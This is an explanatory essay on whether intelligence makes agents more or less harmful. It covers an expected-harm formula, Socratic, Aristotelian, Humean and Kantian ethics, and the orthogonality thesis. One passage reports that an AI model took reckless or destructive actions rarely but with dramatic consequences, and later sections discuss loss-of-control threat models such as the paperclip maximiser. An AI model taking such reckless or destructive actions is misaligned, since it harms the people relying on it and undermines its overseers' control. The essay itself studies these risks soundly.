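# Intelligence, harm and the ethics of pursuing knowledge and power

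## What it means for an intelligent agent to be prone to harm

Moral philosophers have long studied the relation between intelligence and harm, and psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken it up more recently. The central question is whether an agent (a person, an institution, a machine or anything else that acts in pursuit of goals) becomes more or less likely to do harm as it becomes more intelligent. A related question is whether seeking knowledge or power carries a moral risk regardless of who seeks it.

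Philosophers have long disagreed about whether intelligence leads to good behavior. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that people do wrong out of ignorance, which implies that anyone who understood enough would behave well. Müller and Cannon (2021) make a related but weaker claim in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They point out that people reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and then act on the revised goals, and they expect that an intellect far greater than ours could do the same. Someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could come to ask whether the counting was worth it.

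Other philosophers treat intelligence as a tool, as useful to a poisoner as to a physician. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known modern version of this view, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If he is right, greater intelligence makes a kind agent more helpful, a cruel agent more dangerous, and an indifferent agent dangerous to anyone in its way.

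Some of this disagreement is about what words mean. Someone who thinks clever people are dangerous and someone who thinks wise people are safe may both be right, because cleverness and wisdom are different.

### Intelligence and its neighbours

Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. Bostrom chose this definition because it bears most directly on what an agent will do. It leaves out much of what people associate with being reasonable. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. But the man can be highly intelligent by Bostrom's definition, because he may still plan superbly around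 the preference, for example by booking every painful operation for a Tuesday.

Müller and Cannon call this narrow skill instrumental intelligence and distinguish it from general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. They argue that writers on AI risk conflate the two. This is a fair criticism, and a reason to keep the narrow definition here. If intelligence included good judgement about goals, intelligent agents would be better agents by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. On the narrow definition, the hopeful view is a claim that could be false, namely that agents who plan well also tend to examine their goals and improve them when they do. The claim that examining goals tends to improve them needs its own support, since people have also reasoned their way into worse goals.

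Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is good judgement about both what to aim at and how to achieve it. He distinguished it from mere cleverness.

Capability is what an agent can bring about, given its intelligence, resources and position. A brilliant strategist loses almost all of her capability in solitary confinement, though almost none of her intelligence. Holding the keys to a reservoir gives even a dull man a great deal of capability. Definitions in the AI literature tend to assume ideal circumstances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) counts as capabilities the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which having a capability means that a system would reliably succeed if it "tried". Those definitions suit a laboratory that wants to know what a system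 might do one day, but a judgement of how much harm an agent will do in its present position has to take that position into account.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Filing a tax return, one of Bostrom's examples, is an instrumental goal for many people and a final goal for almost no one. The distinction matters when inferring motives from conduct, because two agents with entirely different final goals can want the same money or office.

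Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. It is broader than capability, since a locksmith is very capable with locks, but a head of government can change the tax code, close a border or start a war. Power over others is the narrower ability to decide what happens to them. A rich hermit has plenty of power but little over anyone else, and a prison guard may have little power beyond the power to decide what happens to prisoners.

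To harm someone is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers dispute how to set this baseline, for example when a second assassin would have killed the victim if the first had not. But the rough definition is enough to separate harm from wrongdoing. A baker who wins a rival's customers by selling better bread harms the rival without wronging him. It is also possible to do wrong without causing harm, as when a poisoner's intended victim never drinks from the cup.

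### How often, how well and how badly

"Prone to harm" can describe an agent that often chooses harmful acts, one that usually succeeds when it tries, or one whose successes do great damage. In ordinary speech, people switch between these senses without noticing. A petty thief whom shopkeepers nearly always catch is prone to harm because he keeps trying. An accountant who embezzled once in thirty years and ruined a pension fund is prone to harm only because the damage was enormous.

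An agent's propensity to harm is how often it chooses to do harm when it has the opportunity. If someone has never handled other people's money, we can't tell from their clean record whether they would embezzle. Criminal convictions are an even worse guide, because they depend not only on whether a person was willing to offend, but also on whether they had the chance and whether they got away with it.

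Whether willingness and ability can be measured separately is an empirical question, and AI systems, which researchers can test thousands of times, provide some evidence. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in psychological testing, in which the probability that a subject succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. In this model more ability always raises the chance of success, but an agent can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. So for a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and then rescale the result so that success is likely only when the propensity lies between the two limits.

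One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. An agent that can calculate these averages may still choose wrongly, taking the chance of $500 if it is reckless or the certain $10 if it is timid.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four mild traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and readiness to assert things one does not know. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out questions, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The result supports separating propensity from capability in principle, but it does not measure willingness to harm. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*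 (2026) extends the method to more traits drawn from psychometric work.

Policy documents on AI make the same distinction between capability and propensity. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), estimating how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. However, *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no agreement on which capabilities and propensities an AI system would need before people could lose control of it.

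An agent's success in causing harm depends on the target as well as the agent. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a study of how the United States should divide its counter-terrorism money among cities, gives the example of a car bomb, which is more likely to do serious damage at an ordinary hotel than at a fortified base. Damage also comes in different kinds, which can't simply be added together. The study compares a crowded business district, where an attack might kill many people, with a refinery, where an attack might cause as much economic loss but fewer deaths. Which attack is worse depends on the values of whoever is judging, and so does any single figure for damage.

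Agents also do harm without choosing to, as when a nurse misreads a label or a driver skids. Skill generally reduces this kind of harm, and this is the clearest way intelligence makes an agent safer. Recklessness lies between choice and accident but should be classed with choice, because a driver who sees a warning sign and speeds up knowingly takes a risk, even if he means no harm.

### Expected harm

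These pieces fit into one expression:

expected harm per opportunity = (willingness × success rate × damage) + accidental harm

Willingness is the probability that the agent chooses a harmful act when it has the opportunity. The success rate is the probability that the act, once chosen, does damage, and damage is the average amount done in those cases. The product in brackets has a close precedent in security studies, where RAND defines terrorism risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that an attack does damage, times the expected damage if it does. *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 works, found that the literature centers on definitions of this type. RAND's analysts add that there is no threat from intent without capability or capability without intent, just as the product is zero when any factor is zero.

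This example compares two hypothetical employees and measures damage in units of £1,000 lost to their employer. Agent A is a careless trainee with few scruples and little talent for fraud. Agent B is a competent and mostly honest finance director.

| Agent | Willingness | Success rate | Damage | Accidental harm | Expected harm per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
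| B | 2% | 60% | 10 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| B, more scrupulous | 0.5% | 60% | 10 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

B is a fifth as willing as A to do harm and causes a tenth of the accidental losses, but still costs the employer more than twice as much each time. The two cost the same when B is willing to do harm about 0.83% of the time, a twelfth as often as A, and B costs less than A if that falls to 0.5%.

A and B also cause different kinds of harm. About nine-tenths of A's harm is accidental, so A needs training, and a lecture on honesty would barely help. Nearly all of B's harm is chosen. So as agents become more capable, their remaining harm increasingly depends on what they are willing to do, and small differences in willingness that would hardly matter in A become decisive.

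Expected harm is proportional to the number of opportunities, and people give more opportunities to agents they trust. Suppose the employer notices that the scrupulous B is safer per opportunity and so lets B handle 200 transactions for every 100 of A's. B's expected harm is then 7 units against A's 5.5, so the safer agent has become the larger source of expected loss. The employer may well be right to do this, since the expression leaves out everything useful that B does with the same access.

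Something like this has happened with an AI system. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions at a uniquely low rate, but that these actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. Anthropic attributed the added risk to greater capability and the new uses it allowed, not to worse alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) divides the problem much as the expression does, into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds, and excludes "honest mistakes". It describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far and the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

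Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction with an analogy quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*: a careful, seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. Transformer's news report *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains that climbers hire experienced guides to take them to dangerous places. This is a company's judgement of its own product, with no published figure for each factor. Anthropic revised this judgement in September 2026, when it released newer models, raising its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low and citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

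Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argue that formulas of this kind, which multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence, ignore correlations between them, and that these correlations can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of the original B's opportunities involve possible damage of 1 and half involve possible damage of 19, so that the average is still 10, and B is willing to cheat 2% of the time overall. If B cheats only when the stakes are low, the expected harm, including accidents, is 0.017, well under A's. If B cheats only when the stakes are high, it is 0.233. Multiplying the averages gives 0.125 in both cases. The remedy is to measure damage over the harmful acts that succeed instead of over everything the agent might have done, but that requires knowing which moments the agent picks. Picking the moment is part of planning, so this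 difficulty is likely to grow with intelligence.

Small probabilities of harm are hard to observe. An agent with a 2% chance of choosing harm at each independent opportunity has about a 13% chance of getting through a hundred of them without doing so. At 0.5%, the chance is about 61%. The employer therefore cannot tell from a hundred harmless transactions which B they have hired, which determines whether B is better or worse than A. RAND's analysts also concede that an average hides extremes. Even the more scrupulous B can do ten times as much damage in one act as A can.

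### The pursuit of knowledge and power

The expression also helps show where the two traditions disagree. Those who expect intelligence to improve an agent are mostly talking about willingness, while those who fear intelligence often have success and damage in mind. Both could be right about the same agent. Strictly, the claim that intelligence causes harm means that raising an agent's intelligence, with its other circumstances unchanged, would raise the total. An association would not establish this, since intelligent people may do more damage only because employers and voters put them in positions where they can do more damage.

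The claim that seeking knowledge or power is wrong or risky is about an activity rather than a trait, so it can apply to seekers who are not intelligent. A mediocre chemist can publish a recipe for poison gas, and a dull politician can win command of an army. If the claim is that the seeking is risky, the expression still applies. Knowledge can raise the success rate, power can raise both the damage and the number of opportunities, and if holding power wears away scruples, it also raises willingness. If the claim is that the seeking is wrong in itself, the expression has no term for it. For example, a man who reads his neighbour's diary out of curiosity, learns nothing he can use and never tells anyone has perhaps harmed nobody, but most people would still say that he should not have read it.

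## Whether knowing what is good makes an agent good

Socratic intellectualism is the view, which Plato attributes to Socrates, that people do wrong only because they are mistaken about what is good. If it is true, anyone who knows enough about what is good will be unwilling to do harm, and the remedy for deliberate harm is teaching. Aristotle, David Hume and Immanuel Kant all rejected some part of the view, and Plato himself provided some of the best material against it.

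### Socrates' argument

The shortest version is in Plato's *Meno* (translated 1924). Meno, a young aristocrat, says that some people desire bad things while recognising that they are bad. Socrates answers him in steps:

1. Someone who desires a bad thing either believes that it is good or recognises that it is bad.
2. If he believes that it is good, then what he wants is something good, and he has made a mistake about where to find it.
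3. If he recognises that it is bad, he knows that getting it will harm him.
4. Harm makes people miserable in proportion to its size, and nobody wants to be miserable.
5. So nobody desires a bad thing while recognising that it is bad.

It follows that everyone desires the good, and that one man can be better than another only in his ability to obtain it. Socrates then gets Meno to admit that this ability must include justice, since a man deserves no credit for gold he acquires unjustly.

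"Bad" in step 3 means bad for the person who gets the thing. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a swindler who knows his victims will lose their savings and expects to enjoy the money, because the harm falls on other people. To cover this case, Socrates needs another premise, that injustice damages the unjust person more than it profits him. Plato has Socrates defend that premise at length in the *Gorgias*, and in the *Republic* in response to the story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible. Without that premise, the *Meno* shows at most that people do not knowingly harm themselves.

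Even that looks false, since people knowingly drink too much and put off going to the dentist. Plato's *Protagoras* (translated 1924) discusses this problem through a conversation between Socrates and Protagoras, a famous sophist, or paid teacher. Socrates says that most people think of knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They say they knew what was best but did not do it because pleasure overcame them.

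Socrates asks these people why they call such pleasures bad. He thinks they would have to answer that overindulgence in food, drink and sex leads to disease and poverty, which are painful. They also call military service and surgery good, though painful, because they later lead to health, wealth and the safety of cities. So their only standard of good and bad is pleasure and pain. Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "good" in their explanation, which becomes that a man does evil, knowing it to be evil, because the good overcame him. This is absurd. Socrates can make sense of it only if the man accepts a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. Nobody who saw their sizes correctly would accept that exchange, so the man must have misjudged them.

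According to Socrates, people misjudge pleasures and pains because these look larger when they are near, as physical objects do. Suppose an evening's drinking brings 3 units of pleasure, followed by a hangover that brings 5 units of pain. A week beforehand both are far off, and the drinker plans to stay sober. At the bar the pleasure is near but the hangover is still distant, so it looks like only 2 units of pain, and he orders another glass. He would avoid this mistake if he had an "art of measurement" that corrected for distance. Plato has Socrates conclude that "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil". Socrates then applies this to courage, arguing that cowards refuse to go to war because they don't know what is and is not worth dreading.

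Socrates' argument rests on his imagined opponents' admission that pleasure is the only good, which he invites them to withdraw if they can. Someone who values both loyalty and comfort, and has no common unit for measuring them, may betray a friend for comfort and know exactly what he gave up. But even if pleasure is the only good, the argument has a gap. The nearness of a pleasure might make a person want it more while he still judges its size correctly. A drinker could then know that the hangover will outweigh the pleasure of the wine, and drink anyway. Socrates can rule this out only by assuming that the strength of a desire always follows the estimate, which is what most people were denying in the first place.

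### Weakness of will

Philosophers call it weakness of will, or *akrasia*, when a person freely and intentionally acts against his own judgement of what would be best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) covers the modern debate about whether this ever happens.

R. M. Hare, writing in the 1950s, thought that anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something will do it if he can. He argued that moral judgements exist to guide conduct, so "I ought to do this" must entail an instruction to oneself, "let me do this", and that sincerely assenting to an instruction means carrying it out if one can. A person who fails to do what he says he ought to do is therefore either unable to do it, as Hare thought Medea was when her passions overwhelmed her, or insincere, in that he means only that other people would say he ought to.

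Both kinds of case exist, but they do not seem to cover everything. J. L. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," and described a dinner at which the ice cream is divided into one segment per guest. He is tempted to take two and does so, without snatching or gobbling, and without being overcome by an irresistible urge.

Donald Davidson tried in 1970 to allow for weakness of will while keeping a close tie between judgement and desire. On his account, the weak-willed person judges that the reasons he has considered, taken together, favour abstaining, but never concludes outright that abstaining is better. Similarly, a detective can see that the evidence points to a suspect without having decided that the suspect is guilty. Michael Bratman replied with the example of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine the night before an early start.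 When a friend suggests that he must think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam is acting against his own outright conclusion, which Davidson's theory does not allow.

Alfred Mele explains such cases by arguing that how strongly people want something can be out of line with how good they judge it to be, often because the reward is close at hand. Socrates also thought that nearness leads people astray, but he thought it distorts their judgment of how good the thing is rather than the strength of their desire for it. Sam's case favours Mele, if Sam is describing himself correctly.

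Judging an act best does have a special influence on action. As Hare pointed out, if it were like judging a stone the roundest on the beach, choosing the worst act available would be no odder than picking up a different stone. But people do find Sam odd. The most defensible position is that judging an act best normally moves a person towards it, but sometimes not far enough to make him do it. Motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, is compatible with such failures as long as other motives can outweigh that one. On this view, knowing what is good makes an agent less likely to choose harm but does not rule it out.

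Acting firmly on one's judgement also prevents harm only when the judgement is sound. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because Jim is Miss Watson's property. He cannot bring himself to do it. By his own standards this is weakness, but it saves Jim. Socrates could fairly answer that Huck had a false belief, not knowledge. But people act on what they take to be knowledge, and a more resolute Huck with the same beliefs would have handed Jim over.

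### The skilled liar and the gifted criminal

In another dialogue, Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated 1926), knowledge seems to make people better at doing wrong. The sophist Hippias claims that Homer's Achilles is truthful, that Odysseus is a liar, and that these are opposite kinds of man. Socrates asks him who is best able to lie about the product of three and seven hundred. An ignorant man trying to lie might say 2,100 by accident, so only someone who knows the answer can be sure of avoiding it every time. Socrates concludes that the good calculator is best able both to tell the truth and to lie about numbers, and that the truthful man and the liar are therefore the same man.

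Socrates then extends the argument from lying to every kind of error. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who cannot run fast, and an archer who misses on purpose is better than one who cannot hit. A doctor who harms a patient deliberately has more medical knowledge than one who does so by mistake. If justice is also a power or a kind of knowledge, the better soul will be the one that does injustice deliberately, and the man who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", will be the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates says he cannot accept it either.

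The conclusion is so unwelcome that readers have looked for a premise Plato meant them to reject. According to *The Sage and the Sophist*, O'Brien finds it in the words "if there be such a man", which allude to the doctrine that no man errs voluntarily. On that doctrine, the deliberate wrongdoer who would have been the good man does not exist. Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, argues along similar lines that the just man refuses to do injustice because he does not want to. These readings keep Socrates consistent, but only by adding a claim about what the just man wants. Knowledge of arithmetic includes no such desire, since a man can know every multiplication table and have no wish to tell anyone the truth.

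In Plato's *Republic* (translated 1930), Socrates claims that philosophers ought to rule, and he has to explain why so many people with philosophical talent turn out badly. He answers that courage, quickness in learning and a good memory themselves help to corrupt a person whose upbringing is bad, as do looks, money and family connections. He argues that the more vigorous a seed is, the further it falls short of its proper growth when it lacks the right food, season and soil. In the same way, he says, great crimes come from strong natures that a bad education has spoiled, while a weak nature never does anything great, whether good or evil.

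Socrates describes how a gifted boy is spoiled. The boy leads the others in everything, and his relatives and fellow citizens flatter him because they expect him to become powerful. Crowds in the assembly, the law courts and the theatre roar their approval and disapproval until he calls honourable whatever they call honourable. He comes to think himself fit to manage the affairs of Greeks and foreigners alike, and when someone tells him quietly that he has no sense and must work to acquire it, he does not listen. Plato's translator Paul Shorey thought the portrait was probably of Alcibiades, the brilliant Athenian general who at different times served Athens, Sparta and Persia. Socrates says that men of this type do cities the greatest harm and also the greatest good.

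A little later Socrates mentions people with a reputation for being bad but smart. They see keenly whatever interests them, but they use their sight for bad ends, so the better they see, the more damage they do. On this account, education has to turn the whole soul to face the right way, because it cannot put sight into the soul.

The passage is consistent with the *Protagoras* if the smart villain does not know what is good. But it makes this ignorance much harder to cure. In the *Protagoras* people need a technique for measuring pleasures and pains, which a sophist might offer to teach for a fee, while in the *Republic* they need years of training, starting in childhood, that changes what they love.

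Plato argues that a bad upbringing harms gifted natures most, but his evidence is a doubtful analogy with plants. Vigorous plants often cope best with poor soil. His claim that weak natures do nothing great is more secure, because it concerns how much damage people do and does not require gifted people to turn bad more often. People also remember gifted criminals more than petty ones, which would make talent look corrupting even if it were not.

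### Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle explained why the *Hippias Minor* goes wrong. In the *Metaphysics* he distinguishes powers that involve reason from powers that do not. Fire can only heat things, but medicine can produce both health and disease, because a doctor who understands health also understands what destroys it. A power of this second kind cannot by itself determine which result follows, since it would then have to produce both at once. Aristotle says that desire or choice determines the result.

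A virtue is different, because it is a settled disposition to choose in a particular way. A just person chooses just acts, and the ability to act justly is not enough. Aristotle therefore objects that the *Hippias Minor* confuses the man who is able to lie with the man who chooses to. The dialogue also claims that it is better to limp on purpose than from necessity, which he says is plausible only because "limping" there means imitating a limp. A man who deliberately made himself lame would be worse off than one who could not help it, and the same goes for character. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says more generally that a deliberate mistake counts less against a person than an accidental one in a craft, but more in matters of virtue.

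Book VI of the same work distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to find and carry out the steps that lead to a goal, whatever the goal is. We praise clever people if their goal is noble and call them unscrupulous if it is base. Practical wisdom needs cleverness, but it also needs a correct view of the goal, and Aristotle thinks that vice distorts that view. A greedy man who reasons flawlessly from the premise that money matters most will consistently pursue the wrong goal. So nobody can be practically wise without being good. Aristotle concludes that Socrates was right to think the virtues require practical wisdom, but wrong to think they are simply kinds of knowledge.

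Aristotle also treated weakness of will more carefully than Socrates had. A person can have knowledge without using it, as when asleep, mad or drunk. A drunkard can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and a beginner can string together the sentences of a science, without really knowing what they are saying. Knowledge has to become part of a person, and that takes time. Aristotle compares the weak-willed man to a city that passes all the right decrees but never applies them, and the wicked man to a city that applies bad laws. The comparison suggests that the second city is the more dangerous. In the *Politics* he says that human beings are born with weapons meant for practical wisdom and virtue, which they can easily turn to opposite uses, and that injustice is at its worst when it is armed. Speech is presumably one of these weapons, since he has just been discussing it.

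An obvious objection to this scheme is that if practical wisdom includes being good, wise people are good by definition, which leaves open whether learning improves anybody. Aristotle answers this in his account of how people acquire virtue. They become just by repeatedly doing just acts, usually under good laws and from an early age. He compares those who take refuge in theory instead to patients who listen attentively to the doctor but do nothing he prescribes. His account is a claim about cause and effect, and it could be false. It implies that argument alone will do little for an adult whose upbringing went wrong.

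### Hume and Kant on what reason can do

Aristotle thought that a good person's reason grasps which goals are right, but Hume denied that reason sets any goals at all. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that reasoning only compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will settle his debt, and if he wanted nothing, the total would not move him to act. Likewise, knowing what causes an effect does not move someone who does not care about the effect. Hume concludes that reason alone can never produce an action, and that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thus agreed with the view Socrates had attributed to most people, that knowledge is a slave.

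Hume adds that passions cannot conflict with reason, because they do not represent the world and so cannot be true or false. We may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears a burglar who is not there, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not work. Correcting the belief usually changes the passion. But if a person has all the facts right, no argument can show that his preferences are mistaken. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

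Hume did not expect to meet many people with that preference, because human nature includes calm passions such as benevolence and kindness to children, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. Telling an ordinary person that his carelessness is hurting someone will often change what he does, because he already cares. On Hume's view, then, knowledge can often make people behave better, but it does nothing for a person who lacks the relevant feeling.

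Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) begins by denying that intelligence is good without qualification. Wit, judgement, courage, wealth and power can all be extremely bad when the will that uses them is bad. So can self-control and calm reflection, which ancient philosophers praised highly. Kant says that a scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous, and also more abominable in our eyes. Sam lacks this coolness with his bottle of wine. Curing a bad man of weakness of will would remove one of the few things that get in his way. Kant also says that a physician's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth insofar as each achieves its purpose.

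So far Hume could agree. But Kant thought we can also use reason to work out what we must do regardless of what we want. In his best-known example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. The man should ask whether he could will that everyone in difficulty did the same. If everyone did, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get money by making one. His plan works only if other people keep a rule from which he exempts himself. Kant concludes that the plan is contrary to reason, whatever the man feels about his creditor.

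Kant also held that recognising such a command can move a person to obey it, because awareness of the moral law produces a feeling of respect that comes from reason itself. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a prince who threatens a man with death unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure what he would do, but he will admit that he could refuse, because he knows he ought to. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that even the most hardened scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning at all, wishes he were honest when shown examples of honesty.

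Unlike Socrates, Kant thinks a person can understand the moral law perfectly well and still break it. He says moral commands take the form of an "ought" precisely because human beings do not always do what reason requires. A follower of Hume will reply that respect for the moral law is one more passion, and that someone who did not feel it would be making no mistake in his reasoning. Kant can answer the point about mistakes, since the false promiser does rely on a rule that he breaks. He has much less to say about why this should bother the promiser, and he concedes at the end of the *Groundwork* that human reason cannot explain how pure reason moves the will.

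### Whether knowledge includes caring

A fraudster who targets elderly people can describe accurately what it is like to lose one's savings at eighty, because his work requires him to predict how his victims will feel. He could also write a good essay on why fraud is wrong. Hume would say that he has all the relevant knowledge but lacks a feeling. Kant would say that he knows what he ought to do, could do it, and is to blame for not doing it. Socrates would have to say that the fraudster does not know that fraud is bad, even if he can write a good essay about it.

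This is partly a dispute about the word "know", and Socrates uses it in a familiar way. We say that a man who has never lost anyone doesn't know what grief is, even if he has read about it. If knowing that something is bad includes minding it, knowledge of the good will make people better almost by definition. But if the only evidence of someone's ignorance is that he did wrong, no possible case could count against Socrates, and we can't use his claim to predict how a well-informed person will act. Hare's theory has the same defect, because it lets us infer that Sam was insincere from his drinking alone.

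Aristotle's distinction between reciting and understanding may avoid this problem, since it can be applied before anyone has done wrong. One could ask whether a person notices cruelty without prompting, or feels uneasy when describing it. Most teaching, however, supplies knowledge only in the sense of true beliefs. Whether acquiring those beliefs tends to make people care is an empirical question, and studies of how professional ethicists behave provide some evidence. A factory owner who learns that his waste is poisoning the village well will stop dumping it if he already cares about the villagers, but if he wants them off their land, he can use the same knowledge to drive them out.

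## Whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal

How the factory owner uses his knowledge of the well depends on what he already wants. The orthogonality thesis extends this point to every possible agent, including those far more intelligent than any person. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that an agent could exist at almost any point on it. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would not be hostile to people, but it might take them apart to use the matter in their bodies.

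### What the thesis claims

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, mainly because the search for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. A program that finds the quickest route to a hospital can also find the quickest route to a bank that its user wants to rob. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

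An opponent could reply that sufficient intelligence brings certain beliefs, for example that cruelty is wrong, and that these beliefs change what an agent wants. Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone without a desire would rule this out, but Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on Hume. The beliefs might motivate an agent but be overridden by a stronger desire. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or someone might build a system so unlike a human mind that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires, but still steers events towards a particular outcome. Bostrom does not prove that any of these is possible, but the thesis survives the objection if at least one of them is.

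Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays shows how someone who believes in objective reasons can still accept the thesis. The man knows how much an operation on a Tuesday will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. If he is irrational, it is hard to say what he has failed to work out. If he is making a mistake, he is failing to respond to a reason, and neither more facts nor better planning would correct that.

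The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. A shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order, but this is very unlikely. Bostrom says that the combinations are logically possible, and that this does not make it easy to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal one likes. The thesis's name can mislead, because statisticians often call two variables orthogonal when they are uncorrelated. As Myers and Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), the thesis is compatible with a strong tendency for more intelligent systems to behave better. It counters the claim that a superintelligent machine would have to be good, but does not support the claim that such a machine would probably be bad.

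### Armstrong's narrower version

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less efficient will not stay efficient for long, and an agent whose goal would take five planets' worth of material to write down could not function at all. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

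Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Nothing in the design depends on what the reward is for, so in theory any measurable goal can go with the greatest possible intelligence. Because no computer could run AIXI, he then imagines such an agent with the task of designing a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. If the designer could succeed, an intelligent real-world agent with that goal is possible.

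Someone who denies the thesis for a particular goal, such as making paperclips, has to accept some surprising consequences. Neither training nor evolution could produce a highly capable agent with that goal. A society with a million years and vast resources would fail to build one. The society would not need to share the goal to have a reason to try. Armstrong imagines a powerful and truthful being that will destroy everyone unless they design such an agent, which nobody will ever use. If the thesis is false, even virtuous engineers trying to prevent that destruction could not design the agent.

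These consequences are hard to believe, but they add no independent evidence against the claim that no such agent could exist, because they all follow from that single claim. A determined opponent can accept them all, just as physicists accept that no society could build a perpetual motion machine. But physicists can explain why perpetual motion is impossible, and the opponent also needs to explain why such an agent is impossible.

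Armstrong's argument about machines of roughly human intelligence is more direct. Humans have included saints, serial killers and crowds who enjoyed watching executions. If engineers could copy a human mind, they could build a machine with any goal a human has ever had. This seems right, but it leaves open whether those goals would survive a large increase in intelligence.

### The argument from moral truth

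The best-known explanation of why they might not survive is that an intelligent enough agent would discover what is right and act on it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know these truths.
3. An agent that judges that it ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. This motivation is stronger than the agent's motives for doing anything else.
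5. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would do what it ought to do.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls this combination of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, and motivational internalism is the view that moral judgement is linked to motivation.

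Many specialists accept one of these views, but fewer accept both. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality itself, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. They divided more evenly on internalism, with 41% for and 45% against. If accepting one view were unrelated to accepting the other, about 27% would accept both. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the real share smaller. A survey cannot settle whether the views are true, but it shows that the argument depends on a combination of views that most specialists do not hold.

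Intelligence may not lead an agent to moral truths as it does to mathematical ones, even though nobody can see or touch either kind. A mistake in mathematics tends to produce a contradiction eventually, or a practical failure such as a collapsed bridge. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, may never contradict itself or make a false prediction. Better reasoning would make its plans more consistent without showing it that it should want something else. Bostrom also suggests that grasping moral facts might require some faculty that planning does not.

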